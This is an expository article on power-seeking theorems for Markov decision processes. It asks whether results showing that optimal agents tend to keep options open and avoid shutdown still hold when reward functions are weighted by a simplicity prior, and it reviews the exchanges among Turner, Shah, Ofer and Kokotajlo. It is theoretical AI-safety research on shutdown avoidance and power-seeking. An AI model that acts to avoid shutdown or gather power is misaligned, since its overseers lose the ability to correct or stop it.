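# Power-seeking theorems under simplicity priors: when simple state permutations carry the results over

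## Background: permuted reward functions and description length

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about sequential decision-making. They concern an agent that acts optimally for some goal, in an environment where one action keeps many outcomes within reach and another rules most of them out. Under certain symmetry conditions, the first action is the better choice for most goals.

The power-seeking theorems grew out of a dispute about artificial intelligence. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had argued that a highly intelligent agent would tend to gather resources and resist deactivation almost whatever its goal, because both help with so many goals. Sceptics, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, answered that people with this worry are projecting human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021)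 turned the dispute into a counting problem. They fixed the environment, varied the goal, and counted the goals for which an optimal agent keeps its options open.

The answer depends on how much weight each goal gets. Turner and colleagues take a goal, form every version of it produced by shuffling which states get which rewards, and weight all the versions equally. Someone who expects simple goals to be more likely than complicated ones will want to give simpler versions more weight. A standard way to do this is to base each version's weight on the length of its shortest description.

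### Six versions of one reward function

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent's environment with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Turner and colleagues leave rewards out of the definition to vary them separately. A reward function R assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's goal. A policy assigns an action to each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay.

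A small environment, adapted from Alexander Turner's blog post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, shows the whole mechanism. The agent begins in the state Start. If it shuts down, it moves to the state candy and stays there permanently. If it waits, it moves to the state Wait!, from which it can move to chocolate or hug, both also permanent.

When an agent starts in state s and follows a policy π, the visit distribution f(γ) gives the discounted time it spends in each state. This is the sum, over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of γ^t times the probability of being in that state at step t. Three visit distributions are available from Start.

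- Shutting down puts 1 on Start and γ/(1−γ) on candy.
- Waiting and then choosing chocolate puts 1 on Start, γ on Wait! and γ²/(1−γ) on chocolate.
- Waiting and then choosing hug does the same with hug in place of chocolate.

The value of a policy is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by the reward of its state. An optimal policy maximizes this sum from every state, and an action is optimal when some optimal policy takes it.

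As γ approaches 1, time in the end state swamps everything before it. Turner and colleagues rescale the visit distributions by 1−γ and take the limit, which leaves the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run. They call the results recurrent state distributions. In the example each of the three options shrinks to its end state alone, and an agent that maximises average reward per step shuts down only if no end state pays more than candy. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can fall on the three end states in six ways:

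| candy | chocolate | hug | Optimal action at Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | wait |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | wait |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | wait |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | wait |

Waiting is optimal in four of the six because it leads to two of the three end states. The proportion stays the same when the other two states, Start and Wait!, are included with a reward of 0 each. Shuffling all five rewards over all five states gives 60 distinct versions, and waiting is optimal in 40 of them. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, tabulate the same pattern for a position in the video game Pac-Man where going left means death by ghost and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. Four of the six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes favour staying alive.

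The count depends on taking the long-run view. At γ = 1/2, with no reward on Start or Wait!, shutting down is worth R(candy) and waiting is worth half the larger of R(chocolate) and R(hug). Shutting down is then better in four of the six rows, because the agent reaches candy one step sooner.

### What "most" means

A state permutation φ relabels the states. Applying it to a reward function R gives a reward function φ·R, with each reward moved along with its label, so that (φ·R)(φ(s)) = R(s). The orbit of R is the set of φ·R for all state permutations φ. An involution is a permutation that is its own inverse, so it can only swap pairs of states and leave the rest in place. Swapping candy with chocolate is an involution, but sending candy to chocolate, chocolate to hug and hug to candy is not, because it must be applied three times to return each state to itself.

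Permutations act on visit distributions in the same way, which makes "more options" precise. A set X of visit distributions contains a copy of a set X′ when some involution φ maps X′ into X (φ·X′ ⊆ X). In the example, waiting leaves the long-run options {chocolate, hug}, and shutting down leaves only {candy}. Swapping candy and chocolate maps the smaller set into the larger, but no permutation maps the larger into the smaller.

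Turner and colleagues state their definition of "most" for probability distributions over reward functions. Let f₁ and f₂ each assign a number to every such distribution D; typically the number is the probability that some action is optimal when D generates the reward function. Then f₁(D) ≥most f₂(D) holds when, for every D in the class under consideration,

|{D′ in the orbit of D : f₁(D′) > f₂(D′)}| ≥ |{D′ in the orbit of D : f₁(D′) < f₂(D′)}|.

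A single reward function is the special case in which D puts all its probability on one R. PS is the set of computable reward functions that make the option-preserving action strictly better than the option-closing one, and NPS is the set that make it strictly worse. Reward functions that make the two actions equally good belong to neither set. In this special case, the definition amounts to orbit majority, meaning that PS has at least as many members as NPS in every orbit. A single orbit with more members in NPS violates the condition, but an even split satisfies it.

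The proof is short. Let A be the set of visit distributions open to the agent after the option-closing action and B the set open to it after the option-preserving action, and let φ be an involution with φ·A ⊆ B. Write V(X, R) for the best value that any member of X has under R. Relabelling options and rewards together changes nothing, so V(φ·X, φ·R) = V(X, R). Adding options to a set never lowers its best value. Now take any R in NPS, which means V(A, R) > V(B, R). Then

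V(B, φ·R) ≥ V(φ·A, φ·R) = V(A, R) > V(B, R) ≥ V(φ·A, R) = V(A, φ·R).

Comparing the two ends of the chain shows that φ·R makes the option-preserving action strictly better, so φ·R belongs to PS. The last equality requires φ to be an involution, so that relabelling φ·A by φ gives back A. Because φ is reversible, it also sends different reward functions to different reward functions, and φ·R is in the orbit of R. Each NPS member of an orbit therefore has its own PS partner in that orbit, so NPS members cannot outnumber PS members there.

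In the table, swapping candy and chocolate turns the row 3, 2, 1 into 2, 3, 1 and the row 3, 1, 2 into 1, 3, 2. The argument does not work in reverse, because the same swap turns 1, 2, 3 into 2, 1, 3, and the agent waits under both.

The published theorems need slightly stronger assumptions because they compare the two actions with everything else the agent could do from that state, as well as with each other. Proposition 6.9 in the paper holds at every discount rate and has two conditions. The visit distributions after action a must contain a copy of those after a′, and the agent must be able to reach the states downstream of either action only by taking that action, or an equivalent one, at the state in question. Then a is optimal at least as often as a′ in the orbit-majority sense. If a also allows a further option that is strictly best for at least one reward function, the reverse majority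 fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, so the two actions are not tied in every orbit.

The candy environment does not meet the conditions of Proposition 6.9, as the reversal at γ = 1/2 suggests. No state reached through Wait! has a weight that matches the γ/(1−γ) on candy. The weights would match if shutting down led first to a state called powering-down and only then to candy. The involution that swaps powering-down with Wait! and candy with chocolate would then map one set into the other, with the timing preserved.

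Theorem 6.13 avoids the timing problem by using average reward. Let D and D′ be sets of recurrent state distributions, where D contains a copy of D′. If neither set shares any states with the remaining long-run distributions that are strictly best for some reward function, average-optimal policies tend to end up in D rather than D′. Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can remain forever. If at least one other such state is available, average-optimal policies tend not to end up in the first, and if two others are available, the reverse tendency does not hold. Models of an agent's task often represent shutdown as a state of this kind, with no way out, so Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown.

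The paper defines the POWER of a state as the best value obtainable from it, averaged over a distribution of reward functions and normalised to leave out the reward of the state itself. With rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, candy has a POWER of 1/2, the mean of one draw, and Wait! has 2/3, the mean of the better of two. An action that leads to higher POWER can still be less likely to be optimal. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal with probability 1/3, while the other leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. Despite their names, PS and NPS refer to which action is better, not to POWER.

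### More copies, larger majorities

Orbit majority guarantees only that the option-preserving action is at least as good as the alternative under at least half of the reward functions in each orbit. In the candy example the fraction is two thirds, and Turner's post explains why. If a reward function ranks candy strictly first, swapping candy with chocolate and swapping candy with hug produce two different reward functions, and waiting is strictly better under both.

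Turner and Tadepalli say that B contains n copies of A when there are n involutions φ₁, …, φₙ, each of which maps A to a subset Bᵢ of B and leaves every other Bⱼ unchanged. Take an R in NPS. Under φᵢ·R, the best value in Bᵢ equals the value that A had under R, while every other Bⱼ keeps its old, lower value. Bᵢ therefore has a strictly higher value than all the other copies under φᵢ·R. This means φᵢ·R differs from φⱼ·R′ for every j ≠ i and every R′ in NPS, since Bⱼ has a higher value than Bᵢ under φⱼ·R′. Every NPS reward function therefore has n partners of its own in PS. In every orbit, PS is at least n times as large as NPS, and the option-preserving action is at least as good as the other under at least n/(n+1) of the reward functions.

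With n = 2 this gives two thirds, which matches the share in the table, and three copies give three quarters. The bound can become lopsided in large environments. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one state-based reward function in a million makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die at once. The bound counts only whole copies, so with two ways to die and 51 ways to live, 25 copies fit and the guaranteed share is 25/26. They conjecture a sharper version that would give 51/53. They also extend the result beyond optimal agents to a wider class of "retargetable" decision rules.

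In May 2023, Turner added a warning to the top of his post. He wrote that the post's narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment", the project of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal. This objection concerns how the theorem is used and does not affect the counting argument.

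### Description length and the simplicity prior

Kolmogorov complexity is the usual measure of simplicity for weighting reward functions. It is defined relative to a reference machine, a universal computer that reads a string of bits as a program. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine output x and halt. A string of a million zeros has a small K because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because there is almost never a much shorter program that prints it.

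Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a constant, because one universal machine can run another's programs after reading an interpreter of fixed length. No algorithm computes K for every input, but one can bound it from above by exhibiting a program, and most arguments about K do this.

Conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. It measures how much information x contains that y does not. K(x | x) is a small constant however complicated x is, because the program only has to copy its input.

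The definition requires programs to be prefix-free, meaning that no halting program is the beginning of another. Each program then determines where it ends, so one can follow another on the tape without a separator. The requirement also bounds the sum of the weights. An infinite sequence of fair coin flips, written as bits, begins with a given program of length L with probability 2^−L. No sequence can begin with two different programs, since one would then be the beginning of the other, so these events are mutually exclusive and their probabilities sum to at most 1, a result called the Kraft inequality. Each reward function R has its own shortest program, so the weights 2^−K(R) also sum to at most 1. If every bit string could be a program, there would be 2^L programs of each length L, each with weight 2^−L, and the total would be infinite.

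A simplicity prior, or description-length prior, gives each computable reward function R a probability roughly proportional to 2^−K(R), where K(R) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs R. Each additional bit halves the probability. A common variant adds up the weights of all programs that output R, not just the shortest, and the two versions agree to within a constant factor. In a finite MDP with rational rewards, R is a finite table of numbers, so the program only has to print that table.

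Members of one orbit can have very different probabilities under such a prior. Consider an environment with a million numbered states, and the reward functions that put 1 on a single state and 0 on all others. These functions form one orbit, and describing one of them amounts to naming its state. Naming state number 1 takes almost no bits, while naming most of the others takes close to 20, since 2^20 is about a million. The simplest member is therefore about a million times as probable as a typical one, up to a constant factor that depends on the machine.

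There is a limit to how far apart two versions can lie, and the permutation that connects them sets it. Take a shortest program for R and a shortest program for φ, and put in front of them a fixed instruction to run both and move the rewards accordingly. The combined program outputs φ·R, so

K(φ·R) ≤ K(R) + K(φ) + c,

where c is the length of the fixed instruction and depends only on the machine. If φ is an involution, the same reasoning leads from φ·R back to R, and the two complexities differ by at most K(φ) + c. Since the machine has already produced R by the time it needs φ, one can also replace K(φ) with K(φ | R), which may be smaller. A swap of two states that the machine can name cheaply is a simple permutation, and it moves a reward function only a short way down the scale of probability. An arbitrary shuffle of a thousand states takes about 8,500 bits to specify, and the inequality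 then allows the weight to fall by a factor of 2^8,500. In terms of weights, φ·R has at least 2^−(K(φ)+c) times the probability of R, and adding this up over NPS gives the transfer bound, P(PS) ≥ 2^−(K(φ)+c) · P(NPS).

For some priors, the orbit theorem directly shows which action is more likely to be optimal. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the prior unchanged. Its orbit then has one member, so, as Turner and colleagues point out, the option-preserving action must be at least as likely to be optimal. A simplicity prior generally lacks this symmetry. Each permuted version of it is the simplicity prior of a machine that relabels the states before printing. The theorem guarantees that at least as many of these versions make waiting more likely to be optimal as make shutting down more likely, but it doesn't establish which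 action is favoured under a given machine's prior.

Turner and colleagues describe the members of an orbit as voting on which option is better. They acknowledge in a footnote that this analogy gives each orbit "the counting measure", one vote per member, although people may be more likely to specify some members than others. Suppose that the two rows of the table that favour shutdown take 10 bits each to describe and the four that favour waiting take 13. Counting the rows equally favours waiting by four to two. Under the simplicity prior, the shutdown rows have a total weight of 2 · 2^−10 and the waiting rows 4 · 2^−13, which favours shutdown by four to one. The inequality for K permits this whenever K(φ) + c is at least 3 bits. It is therefore unclear how much of the claim about "most reward functions" holds when the members of an orbit are weighted unequally.

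## The case that simplicity priors keep the result in weaker form

Turner considered unequal weights in 2021. He claimed that some reward functions that favour keeping options open are always only a little more complicated than those that favour closing options off, so a simplicity prior must give them a non-negligible share of its probability. He did not claim that such a prior puts most of its probability on reward functions that favour keeping options open.

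He introduced the idea with the game of Minesweeper, in which a player uncovers squares on a grid and loses on hitting a mine. Suppose the player knows only that at least half of the squares hold mines. A player who clicks uniformly at random has at least an even chance of hitting a mine on the first click, but there are other ways to choose squares. If all the mines are on the right, a player who stays on the left is safe. The player might also pick squares using a bell curve, or draw the coordinates from a simplicity prior.

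Turner then makes the stronger assumption that for every square (x, y), there is a mine at (x, y), at its mirror image (y, x), or at both. The mines then can't all be on the right, because some squares on the left have mirror images that are also on the left. Squares on the diagonal are their own mirror images, so they all hold mines. For any distribution the player uses, the chance of hitting a mine under that distribution and the chance under its mirror image add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

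The player can't count on a simple way of picking a square to be safe, because safe procedures can't be much simpler or faster than unsafe ones. Given any program that outputs a safe square, another program can run it and swap the two coordinates of the result, which gives a square with a mine. The new program is only a few bits longer and hardly slower.

### Proof of the transfer bound

Turner's theorem applies this argument to reward functions, with the involution φ in place of the mirror. For any MDP that meets the conditions of Proposition 6.9 or Theorem 6.13, it gives the transfer bound P(PS) ≥ 2^−(K(φ)+c) · P(NPS).

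The proof begins by finding φ. There are finitely many states, so a program can list every permutation of them, test each one against the conditions of the theorem and output the first that passes. This may be too slow to run in practice, since 20 states already have about 2.4 × 10^18 permutations, but K depends only on a program's length, not its running time. The program also needs a description of the environment to run its tests. Turner at first left out the length of this description and later corrected the omission.

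The next step uses the permutation inequality, K(φ·R) ≤ K(R) + K(φ) + c. Write P(R) = 2^−K(R)/Z, where Z is the sum of 2^−K(R) over all computable reward functions. In terms of probabilities, the inequality is

P(φ·R) ≥ 2^−(K(φ)+c) · P(R).

It remains to add this up over NPS. Every φ·R with R in NPS is a member of PS, and no two of them coincide because φ is reversible. Therefore

P(PS) ≥ Σ P(φ·R) ≥ 2^−(K(φ)+c) · Σ P(R) = 2^−(K(φ)+c) · P(NPS),

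with both sums running over the R in NPS. Reversibility matters in the first step. If φ could send two NPS reward functions to the same PS one, the sum would count that PS function twice and might exceed P(PS).

The proof also works when the prior adds up the weights of all programs for R, because combining each of those programs with the program for φ yields a program for φ·R.

These steps apply beyond power-seeking, whenever a simple reversible operation carries one set of objects into another. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) contains an earlier result of the same form, about inferring what people want from what they do. It splits a person's behaviour into a reward function R and a planner, a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour. For any such pair that reproduces the behaviour, another pair of comparable complexity reproduces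 it with the opposite reward function, −R. One way to build the second pair is to have the planner first flip the sign of its input. Simplicity then gives little reason to think that the person wants R and not −R, provided that the complexity measure uses a computer language that is "reasonable" in the paper's sense. Flipping a sign adds the same few bits for every person, just as exchanging coordinates does on every grid, but the permutation φ has to fit the particular environment.

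### How large a share the bound guarantees

Among reward functions that strictly favour one of the two actions, PS has the share P(PS)/(P(PS) + P(NPS)). The transfer bound is P(NPS) ≤ 2^k · P(PS), where k = K(φ) + c, so this share is at least 1/(1 + 2^k).

| Exponent k, in bits | Guaranteed PS share | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 3 | 1/9 | about 11% |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | about 0.1% |
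| 20 | 1/1,048,577 | about 0.0001% |
| 100 | about 1/(1.3 × 10^30) | about 8 × 10^−29% |

An exponent of 0 would give the same one half as weighting the members of an orbit equally. After the first few bits, each further bit roughly halves the guarantee. Most people would take the share guaranteed at three bits seriously, but at 100 bits it is too small to be of practical interest. Whether "non-negligible" is a fair description therefore depends almost entirely on k.

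In the candy example, suppose again that the two rows favouring shutdown take 10 bits each to describe, the four favouring waiting take 13 each, and k is 3. Waiting is guaranteed a share of at least 1/9, but its actual share is 1/5. Swapping candy with chocolate turns the two shutdown rows into two of the waiting rows, and if those were the only waiting rows, waiting's share would be exactly 1/9. The actual share is higher because it includes the other two waiting rows, which the bound leaves out.

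Because φ is an involution, the permutation inequality also runs the other way. In terms of probabilities,

2^−k · P(R) ≤ P(φ·R) ≤ 2^k · P(R).

Permuting a reward function can thus raise or lower its probability by a factor of at most 2^k. With k = 10, the PS partners of the NPS reward functions could together have between about a thousandth and about a thousand times the probability of NPS. The table gives the worst case, in which every partner takes k more bits to describe than the original.

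PS and NPS can't simply be exchanged in the transfer bound, because φ leaves some PS reward functions in PS. In the candy example, however, shutting down also has a guaranteed share of the probability. Swapping candy with whichever outcome has reward 3 turns the four waiting rows into shutdown rows, with two waiting rows mapped to each shutdown row. If both swaps have an exponent of at most k, then P(NPS) ≥ 2^−(k+1) · P(PS). The lower bound for the option-closing action is about half the one for the option-preserving action, so a bound of this kind gives little information about which action the prior favours.

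Ties lower the guaranteed probability of PS further. Constant reward functions are among the simplest, and they belong to neither PS nor NPS. Turner notes that PS and NPS therefore do not cover all computable reward functions. If ties take up a fraction t of the prior, the probability of PS is at least (1 − t)/(1 + 2^k). With t = 1/2 and k = 3, the guarantee falls from 1/9 to 1/18.

### Why Turner thinks the bound is loose

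Turner does not try to prove that PS is at least as probable as NPS, because some universal machines might make NPS reward functions especially easy to express. For example, a machine could have a one-bit instruction that prints the reward function with 1 on candy and 0 everywhere else, and any result that holds for all universal machines has to allow for this one. The proof also uses only one involution and assumes nothing about how many more options one action leaves available than the other.

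Still, he expects the true share of PS to be well above the guarantee. The guarantee counts a PS reward function only as a permuted version of an NPS one, but many PS reward functions have short programs of their own. A program can put 1 on chocolate and 0 everywhere else by naming chocolate directly, without first naming candy and then swapping the two. If the machine has equally short names for candy and chocolate, the two reward functions are about equally probable, however large the bound on K(φ) is.

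He adds that many permutations besides φ turn NPS reward functions into PS ones, and that each can contribute probability. He also says that most individual NPS reward functions of interest have a probability below one in a trillion, and that he wouldn't be surprised if the bound were loose by several orders of magnitude. The point about individual probabilities adds little, because the bound compares two totals, and their ratio doesn't depend on how thinly the probability is spread within each.

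If k is 10 and the bound is exact, PS has only 1/1,025 of the probability on strict preferences. Permuting the prior by φ gives each reward function the probability its partner had. This moves all the probability on NPS to PS, which then has at least 1,024/1,025. A machine that strongly favours closing options off would therefore have a counterpart that differs only in how it labels the states and favours keeping options open just as strongly.

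Turner finds this troubling if one thinks of φ as a mistake a designer might make when specifying a reward. He considers that reading plausible in many cases but not all. It applies only if the mistake resembles φ, which could be true of confusing the labels of two states but might not be true of leaving out a term in a formula.

He also considers the case in which NPS has zero probability, which would make the bound trivial. He thinks this can't happen, and says he can prove it for a range of situations. He points out that even if it did happen, the option-preserving action would be at least tied for best under every computable reward function. It doesn't happen in the candy example, because the reward function that gives 1 to candy alone is computable and belongs to NPS.

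Turner treated the theorem as modest evidence that simplicity priors encourage harmful behaviour, and guessed that a better bound existed. By 2024 he no longer endorsed the post where he had published the theorem. He still called the post's technical explanations correct, but thought its speculation was wrong.

### A simplicity prior in the definition of POWER

Turner also answered a commenter who objected, in an online discussion, that statements about "most reward functions" suit an agent whose reward function is drawn uniformly, whereas reward functions with shorter descriptions deserve more credence. He replied that his definitions work with any distribution over reward functions, so anyone who believes in a simplicity prior can use it in the definition of POWER and work out what follows.

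In symbols, Turner and colleagues define POWER as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V*(s, γ) is the best value obtainable from s under R, and E is the average over the chosen distribution. With equal weights on the six rows of the candy example, candy has a POWER of 2 and Wait! about 2.67. With the weights from the earlier example, where the shutdown rows are each eight times as probable as the waiting rows, candy has 2.7 and Wait! only 2.2. The choice of prior thus decides which state has more POWER, and Turner's advice gives the person who holds the prior a calculation to do without saying how it will come out.

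The calculation also needs a restriction on rewards. Turner and colleagues define POWER for bounded distributions so that the average exists, but a simplicity prior over all computable rewards is unbounded. Some enormous numbers have very short programs. For example, 2^(2^m) takes roughly as many bits to describe as m does, so its size far outweighs its small probability, and the average is infinite. Limiting rewards to a fixed interval, such as 0 to 1, makes the average finite.

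The same discussion also covered a case where a simplicity prior might strengthen the tendency towards power-seeking. The commenter imagined adding a complete log of the agent's past actions to the state, so that no state can occur twice and the environment branches like a tree. If every state has the same number of available actions and rewards are independent and identically distributed, all states have equal POWER. Turner agreed that most reward functions over such an environment favour no particular kind of action. But he thought the goals people would want to give an agent are much more structured, and that a simplicity prior might roughly capture this structure and bring the tendency back. When the commenter pressed the point, Turner was less sure. Plenty of simple reward functions depend on the log, such as one that gives a reward of 1 if the log begins with a certain short sequence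 of actions.

### Shah's summary

Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the original paper, explained the argument in the Alignment Newsletter. In his example, an agent can go to a local store that sells books and video games, or to a supermarket that sells food, plants, cleaning supplies and tools. If the reward function values books, the local store is the better choice. Mapping the local store to the supermarket, books to food, and video games to plants turns this reward function into one that values food, which makes the supermarket the better choice.

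Shah's main caveat is that the new reward function may be very unlikely. For example, someone may know that the agent will care about books and not about food. But he doesn't think a simplicity prior settles the matter in the sceptic's favour, because for any reward function that doesn't lead to power-seeking, a program can search for a suitable mapping and apply it to produce one that does, with "only slightly higher complexity". His other caveat is that researchers still disagree about whether good models of an environment contain such mappings.

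The argument depends mostly on the word "slightly". In the store example, the mapping fits on one line and might take only a few bits to describe. The transfer bound alone gives no reason to expect such a short mapping in every environment.

Shah had also made a bolder suggestion, which Turner added to his post. If an agent explicitly represents its utility function, that function has to be fairly simple, and Shah thought that simple utility functions were especially likely to lead to goal-directed behaviour. Simplicity would then favour power-seeking to the extent that goal-directed agents seek power. The transfer bound is compatible with this but does not establish it, since the bound holds equally for priors that favour the option-closing action.

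### Kokotajlo's comparison with aligned goals

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, proposed comparing PS with inner-aligned goals and human-aligned goals instead of NPS. An inner-aligned goal makes a trained system try to achieve the objective it was trained on, and a human-aligned goal fits human interests. Both are probably complicated. If a permutation adds less complexity than alignment does, he argued, power-seeking goals should be more probable than aligned ones.

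Kokotajlo's sketch assumed, for illustration, that the simplest reward function of all is at least 20 bits simpler than the simplest aligned one, and that a permutation adds 15 bits of complexity. Permuting the simplest reward function then yields a power-seeking one that is still at least 5 bits simpler than any aligned one, and so at least 2^5 = 32 times as probable. He said that the real constant for a permutation was not 15 bits, but that it might well be smaller than the gap in simplicity, particularly in messy and complex training environments.

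Turner found the conclusion plausible but wasn't sure the sketch worked. The simplest reward function is probably a constant one, and permuting it changes nothing. Other very simple reward functions probably leave the two actions tied as well, and permuting these may only produce more ties. Kokotajlo replied that in that case he needed to start from the simplest reward function that does not make both actions optimal.

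With that change, the step from simple goals to power-seeking ones works. Let R₀ be the simplest reward function that strictly favours one of the two actions. If R₀ is in PS, it is the simplest PS reward function. If it is in NPS, then φ·R₀ is in PS and takes at most k more bits to describe. Either way, the simplest PS reward function is at most k bits more complex than R₀. It is therefore simpler than every aligned goal if the simplest aligned goal is more than k bits more complex than R₀, but neither Kokotajlo nor Turner estimated that gap.

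The sketch also compares only the simplest member of each set, but a set's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its members. The sets are not mutually exclusive either. PS contains every reward function that strictly favours the option-preserving action at one particular state, and an aligned goal may do that too, since an agent that wants to help people will often have good reason to keep its options open. A high probability for PS therefore does not imply a low probability for aligned goals.

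## The case that the bound says little in complex environments

The transfer bound is useful only if K(φ) is small. Turner thought it was, because a short program can search for φ. In 2021 a commenter named Ofer objected that the search program isn't short, because it has to contain a description of the environment it searches.

The code that lists and tests permutations is the same for every environment. But it has to check whether a permutation maps the options after one action into the options after another, and those options depend on which states lead where. That information therefore counts towards the program's length. If input didn't count, every string would have almost no complexity, because a short program could copy it from the input.

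### How long the search program is

Ofer estimated that even for a very simple MDP, the environment and the checking code together take far more than 100 bits. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of ordinary text, which is little room for code that computes visit distributions and compares sets of them.

The environment's share grows quickly. If an environment has n states, m actions and no randomness, a plain table of its transitions lists one next state for each pair of state and action, which takes about n · m · log₂ n bits. The candy example, with five states and two actions, needs about 23 bits. An environment with 20 states and four actions needs about 346, and one with 1,000 states and four actions needs about 40,000. But the environment's share depends on the length of its shortest description, which can be much shorter than the table if the environment is regular. The rules of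 a video game, for example, may fit in a few thousand lines of code even if the game has more states than anyone could list.

Changing the reference machine doesn't remove the problem. A machine with the checking code built in would shorten the search program for every environment, but it could not make every environment's description short. There are fewer than 2^L programs shorter than L bits, so only finitely many environments can have descriptions below any given length. This is why Ofer called the supposed constant "an unbounded integer".

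Ofer estimates that the exponent from the search program is above 100 even for small environments, so the transfer bound's lower limit on the probability of PS is less than 8 × 10^−31 times the probability of NPS.

### The exchange between Shah, Ofer and Turner

The exchange took place under a later post by Turner, which extended the theorems from MDPs to agents that assign utility to whole histories. A reader asked whether the results would "go out the window" under a simplicity prior. Shah replied that the numbers would change but the conclusion would probably be similar. He said that for every reward function that does not favour power-seeking, there are N that do, each with at most "a small constant more complexity". He had relied on the same kind of search program in the Alignment Newsletter.

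Ofer first questioned the number N, since a program generally needs about log₂ N bits to specify one of N permutations. Shah accepted this and added a term of order log N, which he described as the bits needed to specify how many times to apply the permutation. He still thought power-seeking would be only a little less probable than the alternative, and he didn't expect even that bound to be tight.

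Ofer then objected to the constant itself, because the program has to represent the whole MDP. He also pointed out that φ is its own inverse, so applying it repeatedly only alternates between two reward functions. Shah agreed on both points. He now said the extra number would have to pick out the kth suitable permutation that the search finds. He retracted his original claim and marked the paragraph as wrong, but left it up for the record. He still expected similar results to hold in practice, but he now thought the case for them was weaker than he had believed and the effect was probably weaker too.

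Turner at first resisted the objection, replying that the discussion was about a broad class of environments, represented as joint probability distributions over actions and observations, not about MDPs. He also said he didn't follow the remark about an unbounded integer. But a probability distribution takes bits to describe just as an MDP does, so changing the formalism doesn't remove the need for those bits.

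Turner also expected a simplicity prior to change his conclusions in degree but not in kind. His reason was that a short program can describe a utility function that equals 1 if the agent takes a particular action at a particular point in its history, and 0 otherwise, and such functions can make any sequence of actions optimal. Those conclusions concerned utility functions over complete records of the agent's actions and observations. His post had argued that, without further assumptions, such functions show no general tendency to favour one action over another. The argument therefore supports the absence of a tendency in that setting, and doesn't repair the bound for reward functions over states.

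Turner also published a correction to the post that contained the original theorem. He withdrew the claim that the constant is independent of the MDP, writing, "at least, the arguments given don't show that." He concluded that the lower bound is weaker for more complex environments, but left open whether a large number of suitable permutations could offset this.

### Why a weak guarantee does not make power-seeking improbable

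The transfer bound holds in every environment that meets the theorem's conditions, though a larger exponent makes it less informative. Ofer refuted only the argument that the exponent must be small.

The exponent may still be small in a particular environment. A program shorter than the search program may produce φ. For an arbitrary environment with 1,000 states and four actions, writing φ out in full takes at most about 8,500 bits, far less than the 40,000 needed to describe the environment. Someone who takes the environment as known could also replace K(φ) with the complexity of φ given the environment, which leaves out the bits needed to describe the environment.

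A weak guarantee also doesn't show that a simplicity prior makes power-seeking improbable. Suppose that the only known program for φ in the candy example leads to an exponent of 100. If all six rows of the table take 12 bits each to describe, waiting has two thirds of the probability. With the earlier lengths of 10 bits for each shutdown row and 13 for each waiting row, it has one fifth. The guarantee is the same in both cases, about 8 × 10^−31. Ofer concedes this point in an edit to his comment, where he says that the constructed reward functions may happen to be more probable than the proof sketch implies, but that the sketch doesn't show that they are.

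In one important case, a different argument does give a constant that is independent of the environment. Suppose that the option-closing action leaves exactly one outcome, as immediate shutdown does. If a reward function R makes this outcome strictly better than everything available after the other action, then −R makes it strictly worse than everything available after the other action. Flipping the signs therefore turns every NPS reward function into a PS one, and never sends two of them to the same place. The instruction to flip signs has the same length in every environment, so

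P(PS) ≥ 2^−c′ · P(NPS),

where c′ depends only on the machine. Where rewards have to lie between 0 and 1, 1 − R does the same job as −R.

This argument fails once the option-closing action leaves two outcomes open. If these have rewards 10 and −10 and everything else has reward 0, the option-closing action is better under both R and −R. Even where the argument works, it shows only that PS has a share that doesn't shrink as the environment grows. It would work equally well if the other action left only one outcome open, so it gives no reason to think that PS is more probable than NPS.

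### Environments with no exact permutation

In his complaint about the search program, Ofer assumed that a φ exists. But he also argued that when the dynamics are random there may be no φ, in which case K(φ) is undefined and the transfer bound doesn't apply.

His example was Pac-Man. Turner and colleagues describe a position in which going left kills the agent immediately, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. They use Corollary 6.14 to conclude that average-optimal policies tend not to go left. The corollary requires at least two states that the agent can be certain of reaching and staying in forever.

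Ofer imagined a version of the game in which at least one ghost always moves at random. An agent that dies at once spends all its long-run time in a single game-over state. An agent that survives can't be certain of reaching any particular final state, because the state includes the ghosts' positions, so every long-run distribution available to it is spread over several states. A permutation only reorders the entries of a distribution, so it can't turn a single entry of 1 into several smaller ones. This objection may not apply to the original game, because as far as Ofer could tell from a quick search, its ghosts move at random only when they are frightened and can't kill the agent.

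The argument also depends on how much detail the game-over screen shows. On the podcast AXRP (2021), host Daniel Filan asked what happens if the screen shows only the words "game over". Turner agreed that average-optimal policies would then have no general tendency to stay alive, since every game ends in the same state. If the screen also shows the final positions, there are many end states, as the theorem requires. But if the ghosts move randomly, the player cannot be certain of reaching any particular end state, because each one includes the ghosts' positions.

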